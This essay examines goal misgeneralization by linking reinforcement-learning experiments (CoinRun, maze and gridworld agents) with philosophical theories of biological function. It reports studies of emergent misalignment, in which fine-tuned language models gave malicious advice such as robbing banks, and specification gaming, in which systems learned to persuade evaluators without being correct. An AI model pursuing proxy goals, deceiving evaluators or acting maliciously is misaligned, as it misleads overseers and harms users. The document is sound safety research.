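# Goal misgeneralization as a gap between a model's trained function and its present disposition

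## What are goal misgeneralization, selected function and disposition?

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a model keeps its skills in conditions unlike those of its training but uses them for something other than what its designers trained it to do, even though the feedback it received in training was correct. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a system's capabilities carrying over to the new conditions while its goal does not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists goal misgeneralization as one of two possible sources of misalignment, in which a model's goals conflict with what its developers intended.

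Philosophers of biology have long tried to explain how a thing can be for something it doesn't do. A diseased heart that cannot pump blood, for example, is still for pumping blood. One popular explanation is that hearts are for pumping because pumping is what kept hearts in existence. One could similarly say that in goal misgeneralization, the model still has the function training gave it, but its behaviour no longer performs that function. Whether this description works depends on what "function" and "behaviour" mean in it, and a small video game illustrates most of the difficulties.

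### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with the game CoinRun. A character starts at the left side of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates many different levels, so a player who had memorized a sequence of moves would not get far. The player was a neural network that received the pixels on the screen and produced an action. A model's policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does, and a system that acts on its surroundings in this way is called an agent.

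Langosco and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that lead to more reward more likely. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the attempt, and nothing else gave any reward. The intended objective, meaning the goal specified by the reward, was therefore to collect the coin.

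The training distribution is the range of situations a model encounters in training and how often it encounters them. In CoinRun, the training levels varied widely in most respects, but the coin always lay at the right end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random reachable spot. This kind of difference between training situations and later ones is called a distribution shift, and behaviour after such a shift is called "off distribution". The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but more often than not it ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level.

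In every training level, the model got the coin by reaching the right-hand end, so the reward was the same whether it learned to pursue the coin or to go right. Going right was a proxy, something that accompanies the intended objective in training but can diverge from it later. Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization: training must be varied enough to build robust skills, and there must be some such proxy. They add that these conditions do not guarantee the failure, since a model could still learn the intended goal.

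Langosco and colleagues call the goal that an agent's behaviour appears to optimize its behavioral objective. The same behaviour can fit more than one goal. The agent's run to the end of the level fits "move right" and "move towards a tall wall that faces left" equally well, and it took a further experiment to favour one over the other. A behavioral objective is an observer's summary of what an agent does, and it need not correspond to anything like a written goal inside the network. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that goal misgeneralization can occur in a model that contains no internal process of optimization.

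### Wrong rewards and lost skills

Sometimes a model learns the wrong behavior because somebody wrote the reward badly. This is usually called reward misspecification, goal misspecification or specification gaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example in which feedback on answers encouraged persuasion, so AI systems got better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct but no better at producing correct ones.

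CoinRun's reward has no such flaw. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the agent is rewarded if and only if it collects the coin, which is the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by scoring the unintended behaviour with the original reward. If the reward was misspecified, the behaviour scores high because it is what the reward reinforces, whereas an agent that runs past coins scores low on the reward it was trained with.

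The boundary between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization is less clear when the two are defined by their causes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* attributes specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* instead treats under-specification as a frequent cause of goal misspecification, and attributes goal misgeneralization to training on limited data. They seem to disagree about what "the specification" includes. CoinRun's specification is perfect if it is only the reward rule, but incomplete if it also includes the training levels, because none of them separated the coin from the right-hand end. The agent is the same under either definition. Both failures can also occur together, when designers state their goal imperfectly and the model then generalizes it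 badly.

The agent could instead have lost its competence after the shift and walked into the first enemy or got stuck against an obstacle. It would still have missed the coin, but nobody would have said that it was pursuing something else. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability generalization. They consider it less dangerous than goal misgeneralization because an incompetent agent causes accidents, while one that pursues the wrong goal competently can reach arbitrarily bad states.

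To make the distinction exact they compare two hypotheses about a trajectory τ, the record of one run. Either an agent with some reward function R produced it, or a "device" d did, meaning any policy at all, with no goal assumed:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

Each η is a prior weight for how plausible a reward function or device was before anyone looked at the run. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the new environment and, on average over its runs there, $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$, meaning that a goal explains its behaviour better than the absence of one.

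The researchers tested this on a small grid of squares, with policies that had learned to reach a goal in a fixed position. One policy walked reliably to where the goal used to be, and the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. Another had memorized a single route and moved at random everywhere else, and its probability was about 0.07. The definition works in this toy setting, but Langosco and colleagues concede that it is hard to choose a good prior over objectives and that the sums become intractable in large environments. In CoinRun itself, the agent is judged competent by how it plays.

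Under the definition, we assess a policy only by its present behaviour, measuring that behaviour against the reward and checking whether it looks goal-directed. The idea of a selected function adds the history of how the policy came about.

### What a heart is for

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but the noise is not what they are for, even though doctors can learn a good deal from it. On the etiological view (from the Greek for "cause"), the difference lies in why hearts exist today. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which kept animals alive long enough to reproduce, and their descendants inherited hearts. The noise contributed nothing to this, so it is a by-product. Pumping is the heart's selected function, the past effect that explains why hearts were there to be inherited.

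The philosopher Larry Wright gave an early version of the etiological view in the 1970s. He proposed that the function of X is Z if and only if Z is a consequence of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that the first condition makes it unclear how X could have the function Z and fail to do Z. Later defenders of the view dropped that condition and tied function to past selection.

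Millikan's version, in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), is roughly that a thing has F as its function if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, did it partly because of the copied properties, and thereby caused the present thing to exist. (A second clause covers things made by devices that have functions of their own.) Since only the earlier things need to have done F, a thing can have a function it does not perform. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has pumping as its function, because its ancestors' pumping is why it exists. Millikan adds the examples of a can opener that cannot open cans and a mating display that attracts no mate. In the encyclopedia's wording, a thing can have a function to do Z "even if it lacks the disposition to do Z".

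A thing can also have an ability without having the corresponding function. Millikan imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of a person, formed by a cosmic accident. The double's heart pumps exactly as the original's does, but on her account it has no function, because nothing selected it and it isn't a copy of anything. Many philosophers find this absurd. Millikan replies that such a heart is like fool's gold, in that it has the marks by which people recognize purpose but has no purpose. Even someone who rejects this reply can accept that a historical function is a different sort of fact from a present ability.

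Not every account of function allows something to have a function it fails to perform. Robert Cummins defined a part's function by what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system, so anything that functions as a pump must be able to pump. By that standard, a heart that cannot pump does not function as a pump, and clouds arguably have the function of making rain. *Rethinking Functions* (Dong and Piccinini, 2024) contrasts the selection view with another rival, on which functions are regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. Saying that a model has a function it fails to perform requires a notion of function that permits failure, and the etiological, or selection, view was designed to provide one. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes "deployment functions", which also permit failure but depend on what people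 design, deploy or use a system to do, regardless of what happened in its training.

### Everything the agent would do

A system's disposition is what it would do in each possible situation, including situations it has never been in. Salt in a dry cupboard, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water. We can think of the CoinRun agent's disposition as a table listing what it would do in every possible level, including levels that no program will ever generate.

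Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes a neural network in much this way. At each stage of training, he writes, it realizes whatever function describes the transitions it is disposed to make from inputs to outputs. (This is "function" in the mathematician's sense, a rule that pairs inputs with outputs. It has nothing to do with what hearts are for, and the shared word is a nuisance.)

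The reward directly shapes only a small part of the table, the rows for levels that come up in training. Every other row gets its entry indirectly, through the network's structure and the training algorithm's tendency to find some solutions more readily than others that fit the same experience. Researchers call such tendencies inductive biases. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization depends mostly on them, because proxies are common in any complicated environment.

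The CoinRun agent stayed the same when the coin moved. Let π be the policy, D the distribution of training levels, D′ the distribution of test levels, and $J_D(\pi)$ the average reward that π earns on D. Training produced a π for which $J_D(\pi)$ is high, but $J_{D'}(\pi)$ turned out to be low for the same policy. If the agent had been shown a misplaced coin on the last day of training, it would presumably have run past that one too. So when the agent's disposition is said to "no longer serve" a function, it is the levels that have changed. In a heart weakened by disease, the disposition itself has changed. This difference bears on whether a misgeneralizing model has malfunctioned or is merely operating in the wrong conditions.

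### The gap reading

With these terms the tempting description can be more exact. Call it the gap reading of goal misgeneralization. It makes three claims:

1. Training gave the model a function: some effect of its behaviour in training explains why training kept that behaviour.
2. The model still has this function after its conditions change.
3. What the model is disposed to do in the new conditions does not perform the function.

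Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and perhaps each can be false while the others hold. The claim that training confers functions is philosophical. Butlin defends it, holding that when learning from feedback preserves a feature of a system, the feature's function is to bring about the effect that preserved it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) similarly proposes that the function of a configuration of weights (the network's adjustable numbers) in a language model depends on its role in reducing prediction error. The paper acknowledges that training differs from evolution because mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights in the direction of lower error. Someone who thinks that real selection requires variation among competitors could reject the gap reading on that ground, without examining CoinRun.

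A trait can lose its function even though its history of selection cannot change. Emus descend from birds whose forelimbs natural selection kept for flight, but on the usual view an emu's wings no longer have that function. Several philosophers therefore count only recent selection. If traits can lose their functions in this way, a defender of the gap reading has to explain why a model keeps its trained function after training ends, or after further training with different rewards.

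We can run the agent and count the coins it misses, but a missed coin shows that its disposition fails to perform its function only if that function was to get coins. If training kept the agent's behaviour because it led to the right-hand end of the level, then the agent performs its function in the test, and there is no gap. Every successful training run reached both the coin and the end, so the levels alone do not show which effect explains why training kept the behaviour. The reward was for the coin, which gives some reason to favour it. Much of the case for the gap reading depends on whether that reason is enough.

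This reading connects research on goal misgeneralization with philosophical work on function, two literatures that have had little contact. Langosco and colleagues come close to connecting them when they compare their agents with humans, who were selected for reproductive fitness but tend to care more about proxies such as food and love than about how many descendants they have. However, they do not draw a theory of function from the comparison. Butlin applies such a theory to reinforcement learning, but his subject is what makes a system an agent, and he does not discuss goal misgeneralization. Other philosophers have used etiological functions to address a different problem, what the internal states of AI models represent.

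One question is whether the gap reading is the best description of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues already describe the CoinRun agent by contrasting an intended objective with a behavioral one, which requires no theory of function. The gap reading replaces the designers' intention with a fact about training history, so it needs to get some case right that the simpler description gets wrong or cannot handle. In a neighbouring debate, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* gives a reason for doubt: people who study the insides of models mostly want to know how the parts contribute to the tasks we use the models for now, and these contributions may differ from the roles that training stabilized.

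Knowing a model's trained function may not be enough to predict what it will do after a distribution shift. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that engineers train with labels that are always correct. The model may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal on the training distribution, but they differ on code written by an adversary. If a function depends only on which outputs training rewarded, models that learn these two policies have the same function but different dispositions, so nobody could infer their dispositions from their function. Knowing the function might still narrow the possibilities, by ruling out behaviour that would have earned no reward in training or by suggesting which proxies to test, but experiments are needed to find out how much.

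## What have the experiments shown?

The first experiments designed to produce goal misgeneralization date from 2021 and 2022. Most used small networks in simple games, where researchers could make two things occur together throughout training and separate them afterward. Since 2025, much of the work on unwanted generalization has moved to language models, where the failures look more worrying and are harder to classify.

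### Two definitions

A formal definition has to distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from simply failing. The earlier definition from Langosco and colleagues requires that the policy earn low reward in the test and that its runs be more probable under a sum over possible goals (the agent mixture) than under a sum over policies with no goal assumed (the device mixture). The device mixture is easy to specify because $p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)$ is the probability that policy d would produce the run. The agent mixture requires an assumption about how an agent with reward function R behaves. A popular choice is $p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\propto\exp(R(\tau))$, which makes runs that earn more reward exponentially more likely. Bayes' rule then gives each candidate goal a probability proportional to its prior weight times the probability of the observed run under that goal. So in principle one can use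 the definition to identify the behavioral objective as well as detect that there is one.

In the gridworld test of this definition, the misgeneralizing runs were about eight million times more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. However, the researchers scripted those runs as shortest paths from a random start to the goal's former location. The test shows that the formula identifies a clear-cut case, but it provides no evidence about what trained networks do.

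Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, wanted a definition that also works outside reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a little extra training. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, we can view the behaviour as performing that task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when three things hold in the test setting:

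1. The model has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

In a toy example from their appendix, an assistant books flights for Alice by scoring each one on its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights for these are [−1, −5, −3], so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. The assistant learns from two past choices, in both of which she took a non-stop night flight over alternatives with one stop. The weights [1, −5, 2] reproduce both choices because they also penalize stops heavily. But with these weights, the assistant would choose an expensive night flight over a cheaper day flight when both are non-stop. It is capable of serving Alice well, since anyone could change the three weights, but its current bookings fit a different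 goal.

The definition of Langosco and colleagues has no counterpart to Shah and colleagues' first condition. Suppose an agent could no longer collect coins but still ran competently to the right. Langosco and colleagues could count this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. The extra condition seems right, but Shah and colleagues don't specify how quick "quickly" is, and they offer their account of capability only as provisional. Their third condition is also easy to satisfy if any behaviour can count as performing some task, so when they choose examples they require a non-trivial task on which the model does almost as well as possible.

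The main lemma on this point in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, introduced earlier, is that if two substantially different goals are indistinguishable in the training environments, training may produce an agent that optimizes the unintended one elsewhere. The lemma establishes that this can happen but not how likely it is, so we still need experiments.

### Coins, cheese and keys

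The CoinRun agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and it ran past coins placed elsewhere in the test. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the resulting agents pursued it much more reliably in the test, and more randomization helped further.

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch some coins by accident as it runs to the right. To estimate how many, the researchers made the coin invisible and counted how often the agent would have touched it. The agent trained with the coin always at the end missed visible coins less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin apparently still influenced it somewhat, and saying that it ignores the coin is a slight exaggeration. Shah and colleagues repeated CoinRun with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent earned almost the same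 reward whether or not it could see the coin, so it is fair to say that it ignores the coin. It is hard to tell which difference between the two set-ups explains the different results.

In the first maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other mice with the cheese at varying places within a region around the corner. These mice did better in the test as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner was an imperfect proxy for the cheese's position. In Shah and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, by contrast, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. How much variety an agent needs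 seems to depend on the game.

In another maze experiment, the reward was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent had no fixed location to learn. When tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). It therefore generalized by colour rather than shape. Langosco and colleagues say this is goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines, but nothing in its training settled whether it was.

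In Keys and Chests, the proxy is instead a means to the intended end. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good policy. In test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

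Low reward in such tests could also come from incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by also scoring agents on the proxy goal, using a score that plays no part in training. A proxy score is hard to define for keys and chests, so the paper counts the keys an agent carries. Its test levels have at most three chests within reach, so an agent with more than three keys is probably overvaluing them. The results suggest that the agents were still skilled enough to pursue the proxy when they failed at the intended goal.

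The most revealing experiment returns to the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues. Each agent has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to correct the actor. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. A visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate, so the critic, like the actor, had learned a proxy.

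The critic had learned a different proxy from the actor's. In training, moving right also took the agent to the end wall, so the researchers separated the two goals by making the wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should have stopped there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate had peaked just before the wall. This suggests that the actor's behavioral objective was "move right". It also means that two parts of one trained system can favour different outcomes, so it may be a mistake to look for a single goal that the whole system learned.

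### Following the wrong leader

In all these games the researchers had arranged the coincidence that misled the agent, but Shah and colleagues found one case where it arose unplanned. An existing agent, MEDAL-ADR, had learned to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It got a positive reward for each correct visit and a negative one for each mistake, and it could see its past rewards. In many training games an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, so the agent could follow the bot instead of exploring.

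The researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong order. The agent steered skilfully around obstacles, but it followed the anti-expert and collected so many penalties that it scored far below a policy that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The same agent thus showed both goal misgeneralization and a failure of capability. The results support the claim that goal misgeneralization is the more dangerous of the two, because an agent that competently follows a bad leader loses many points, while a stuck agent earns roughly nothing.

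An agent's own success can cause the distribution shift. In Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step games, in which monsters are nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step games. In the longer games it often destroyed every monster but kept collecting shields anyway, and it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. An agent trained on 100-step games, which had experienced monster-free stretches in training, behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent. The 25-step agent's failure was partial, since it did shift somewhat towards apples once the monsters were gone.

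Tree Gridworld has no separate test at all. The agent learns continuously and gets a point for each tree it chops, and the chance that a new tree appears depends on the number n still standing:

$$r=\max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(11)}\right)$$

The chance that a new tree grows is 0.3 per step with ten trees, about 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. Early on, the agent is so bad at chopping that chopping faster is always better. Once it becomes good at chopping, it clears the whole forest and gets almost no reward for a long time, until it learns to leave some trees standing. With the minimum chance set to zero, the trees never came back.

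Shah and colleagues also found a case in a language model, without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt containing ten worked dialogues and an instruction to give the value of the expression when all the variables are known. In each dialogue, a computer evaluates an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, after asking the user for their values. Gopher handled one or three unknowns correctly. Given "6 + 2", which has none, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the right answer after the user replied. This behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

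Their last example is only a possible case of goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps its training contained few harmful questions, so giving an informative answer always earned approval. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first. If they preferred the harmful answers, the feedback was wrong and this is not goal misgeneralization.

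Of these cases, Langosco and colleagues computed their mixtures only for the scripted gridworld runs, and Shah and colleagues mostly inferred capabilities from agents' visible behavior. The classifications below are therefore judgements.

| Case | Goal-directed, with low test reward? | Able to achieve the intended goal, but pursuing another? |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun; cheese in the corner | Yes | Yes, if skill at navigating is enough |
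| Yellow gem or red line | Only if the designers wanted lines | Only if the designers wanted lines |
| Keys and chests | Probably, though it still opens chests | Yes |
| Anti-expert | Yes | Probably, though its ability to explore is uncertain |
| Upside-down view | No | No |
| Monster Gridworld | Partly | Partly |
| Tree Gridworld | Hard to apply without a separate test | Arguable, since it learned restraint only later |
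| "What's 6?" | Does not apply without a reward | Yes |
| InstructGPT | Unclear | Unclear, since the feedback may have been wrong |

We can't tell from these experiments how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to display it.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small, specialized dataset. Its effects can spread well beyond the subject of that dataset. Jan Betley and colleagues found that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code, it gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

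Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and extended it to eight other domains, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each domain they generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They then gave the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated prompts and counted responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions showed no such change, so the change depended on the content of the answers. Training on subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misaligned responses than training on obviously wrong ones.

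Wang and colleagues also produced the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, through reinforcement learning with an automatic grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Because a reward carries much less information than thousands of written examples, they take this result to suggest that training draws on something already present in the model.

They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Amplifying the strongest, which they call a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering against it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report similar results for four openly available models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering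 single features raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment from earlier training. Erosion cannot be the full explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and so had much less alignment to erode, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

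In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to prompts that were closer to their fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning had switched the models to an evil character, that character might have appeared everywhere. The researchers took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and used each model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far the prompts were from the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 after fine-tuning, compared with close to zero in the original models. Changing whether the training data looked like requests for advice or programming tasks, while keeping the content the same, also cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

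The reported correlation is probably somewhat too high. Li and colleagues report it for whichever layer of each network gave the best result, and for the three advice datasets the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer. But the pattern also held for the insecure-code data, which did not have this second problem. The finding is stronger evidence against a wholesale change of character than against persona features, because a feature could be more active on some prompts than on others.

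Surface properties of the data, such as answer length, can mislead researchers about how easily misalignment can be undone. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to remove misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an even faster recovery in Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, where 40 examples of safe financial advice sharply reduced misalignment. But their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, most of this rapid recovery disappeared. It would be useful to run the same check on the 200-example result.

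The broadest measurements come from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and tested eight behaviours separately, among them deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their test had 3,202 items, and they left out any that fell within the subject of the fine-tuning data. If $r_b(M)$ is how often the original model shows behaviour b and $r_b(M')$ is the rate after fine-tuning, they measure the change as a share of the room there was for things to get worse:

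$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_b(M')-r_b(M)}{1-r_b(M)}$$

A rise from 50% to 75% therefore counts as a shift of 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and had no clear relation to model size. Matched fine-tuning on good answers produced almost no shift, much as in the experiments on GPT-4o.

Both ends of this range are hard to interpret. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its score may be due to the model getting worse at answering. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left part of it untouched, which might explain its apparent immunity. Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs.

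The most useful finding is that models that look equally misaligned can be misaligned in quite different ways. Earlier studies often gave each model a single misalignment rate, based on as few as eight questions. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

### Is emergent misalignment goal misgeneralization?

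*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) classifies both as unintended misgeneralization, and that broader label fits. Whether emergent misalignment is also goal misgeneralization depends first on the intended goal, and there are several candidates for that goal when a model is fine-tuned on wrong car advice.

If the goal was to give wrong answers about cars, it doesn't apply to a question about making money, so the model has not failed at it. If the goal was to be a good assistant, the training feedback was incorrect from the start, and the problem is closer to a misspecified reward. The most favourable reading is that the model was supposed to give bad advice about cars and otherwise behave as before. The feedback was then correct about cars but didn't specify what the model should do elsewhere.

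Even then, only part of the definition in Shah and colleagues clearly fits. The model's behaviour is not what its trainers intended, and the model is probably still capable of the intended behaviour, since if a few hundred harmless examples restore it, that is the kind of quick tuning they mean. But it is hard to name another goal that the model pursues competently. Its malice depends on how close a prompt is to the training data, and it takes different forms in different models. A model that recommends robbing a bank in one answer and gives ordinary help in the next is not close to optimal at being malicious.

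The definition in Langosco and colleagues is even harder to apply. Someone would have to specify a reward for the unrelated prompts and then show that a goal explains the answers better than a goalless policy does. A single short answer provides little evidence either way, whereas the CoinRun agent makes a long series of moves that show its direction.

Gopher's question "What's 6?" is the clearest case of goal misgeneralization among the language-model results. It doesn't fit easily with the idea of a gap between trained function and present disposition, because the ten examples that led to the error were in the prompt and didn't change the model's weights.

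## Does training give a model a function, and does the function outlast training?

The agents in the game experiments got their habits from training that changed their weights, unlike Gopher, which was given ten worked dialogues in its prompt. On the gap reading, this training also gave the agents a function, which they still had after the researchers moved the coin. But philosophers developed their theories of function for things like hearts and mating displays, and adjusting a network's weights may not be the kind of history that gives something a function. Even if training can give a model a function, further training might take it away.

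### A single update

The smallest possible case shows most clearly how training can keep a behaviour because of its effects. Suppose an agent stands at a fork and can go left or right. On the right there is a coin, and reaching it earns a reward of 10. The agent has a single adjustable weight, θ, and its probability of going right is

$$p=\sigma(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

At θ = 0 it goes each way half the time. A policy-gradient algorithm, the general type of method behind the CoinRun agent, lets the agent act and then changes θ by

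$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R\,\frac{d}{d\theta}\log\pi(a)$$

Here α is the step size, R is the reward, and π(a) is the probability the agent gave to the action it took. If the agent goes right, the derivative is 1 − p, or 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, θ rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability of going right rises to about 0.62. If the agent goes left and finds nothing, R is zero and θ does not change.

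After two rewarded steps to the right, the probability of going right is 0.71, and after five it is 0.83. The agent now usually goes right because going right led to reward. If the coin had been on the left, the same steps would not have changed the probability. An etiological function requires this kind of explanation, in which the effects of a behavior explain why the agent does it.

A reward alone is not enough for such an explanation. Suppose both paths paid 10. An agent that happened to go right first would still end up at 0.62, but one that went left first would end up at 0.38. The average change in θ from one step is

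$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta]=\alpha\,p(1-p)\,(R_{\rm right}-R_{\rm left})$$

which is zero when the rewards are equal. Training systematically favours going right only if going right does better than the alternative. An agent can also pick up a habit by luck, much as a useless mutation can spread through a small population by chance, and such a habit has no function on that account.

### Leaks, copies and rocks

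By Wright's formula, going right has the function of getting the reward, because it gets the reward and persists for that reason. But the formula also applies to things that have no function. Butlin cites the philosopher Christopher Boorse's counterexample of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The poisoning is a consequence of the leak and explains why it persists, yet poisoning people is not the leak's function. So a defender of the gap reading has to say what training has that the leak lacks.

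Millikan would answer that the leak has no function because it is not a copy of earlier leaks that poisoned earlier repairers. But the agent's habit does not seem to be a copy of anything either, since a training update changes a number and produces no offspring.

Millikan also has a way to give functions to new things, which Roloff defends at length in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. Suppose the function of the mechanism that colours a chameleon's skin is to match whatever the chameleon is sitting on. On a green leaf, its function is then to produce green. The green pattern in turn has the function of hiding the chameleon from predators, even if no ancestor produced that exact pattern. The pattern derives its function from the mechanism that made it, so it needs no selection history of its own.

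Roloff applies this to animal conditioning, which evolved to produce useful habits. Roloff does not discuss machine learning, but the reasoning seems to carry over. Engineers copy training algorithms because earlier copies produced policies that earned a lot of reward. A training algorithm could therefore have the function of producing policies that earn whatever reward it is given, and the CoinRun agent could derive a function from the algorithm together with the coin reward. On this account, the agent would have its function almost from the start of training, before it could play the game well.

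In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) argues instead that the copying requirement is arbitrary. Neurons have no offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do, and he thinks this is enough to give them new functions. Likewise, he thinks a piercing cry gains a function when an infant learns that it attracts its father more reliably than a softer one. On his generalized theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused it to reproduce or persist better than its rivals in a population.

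The restriction to populations is meant to exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but resisting erosion is not the function of a rock's hardness, and biologists never describe a rock as malfunctioning. Garson used to reply that the rocks on a beach are not a population because they don't affect one another's survival. Critics then pointed out that rocks in a rock tumbler do. He now requires that the members of a population affect one another through their use of a common resource, as animals do when they keep each other from a pool of water or help each other reach it. Rocks in a tumbler don't meet this requirement because they damage each other without sharing a resource.

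Roloff considers selection within a population the hardest thing to show about conditioning, whether or not the conditioning system is working normally. It isn't so hard to show that training does this at the fork. The probabilities of going left and going right sum to one, so whatever one tendency gains, the other loses. The two tendencies therefore compete for probability, though it is an unusual resource. In a large network, it is much less clear what is competing.

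As Butlin explains, the philosopher Nicholas Shea avoids the question of populations by listing several processes that can make a feature stable because of its effects, including natural selection and learning from feedback, rather than looking for a single condition that covers every function. On his view, a feature that becomes stable in one of these ways has the function of producing those effects. The gas leak is not on the list. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can bring about an outcome robustly. This reason responds to the worry that he chose the list to get the right answer. Butlin adds that every real learning process has a function of its own, because it comes from natural selection or from design.

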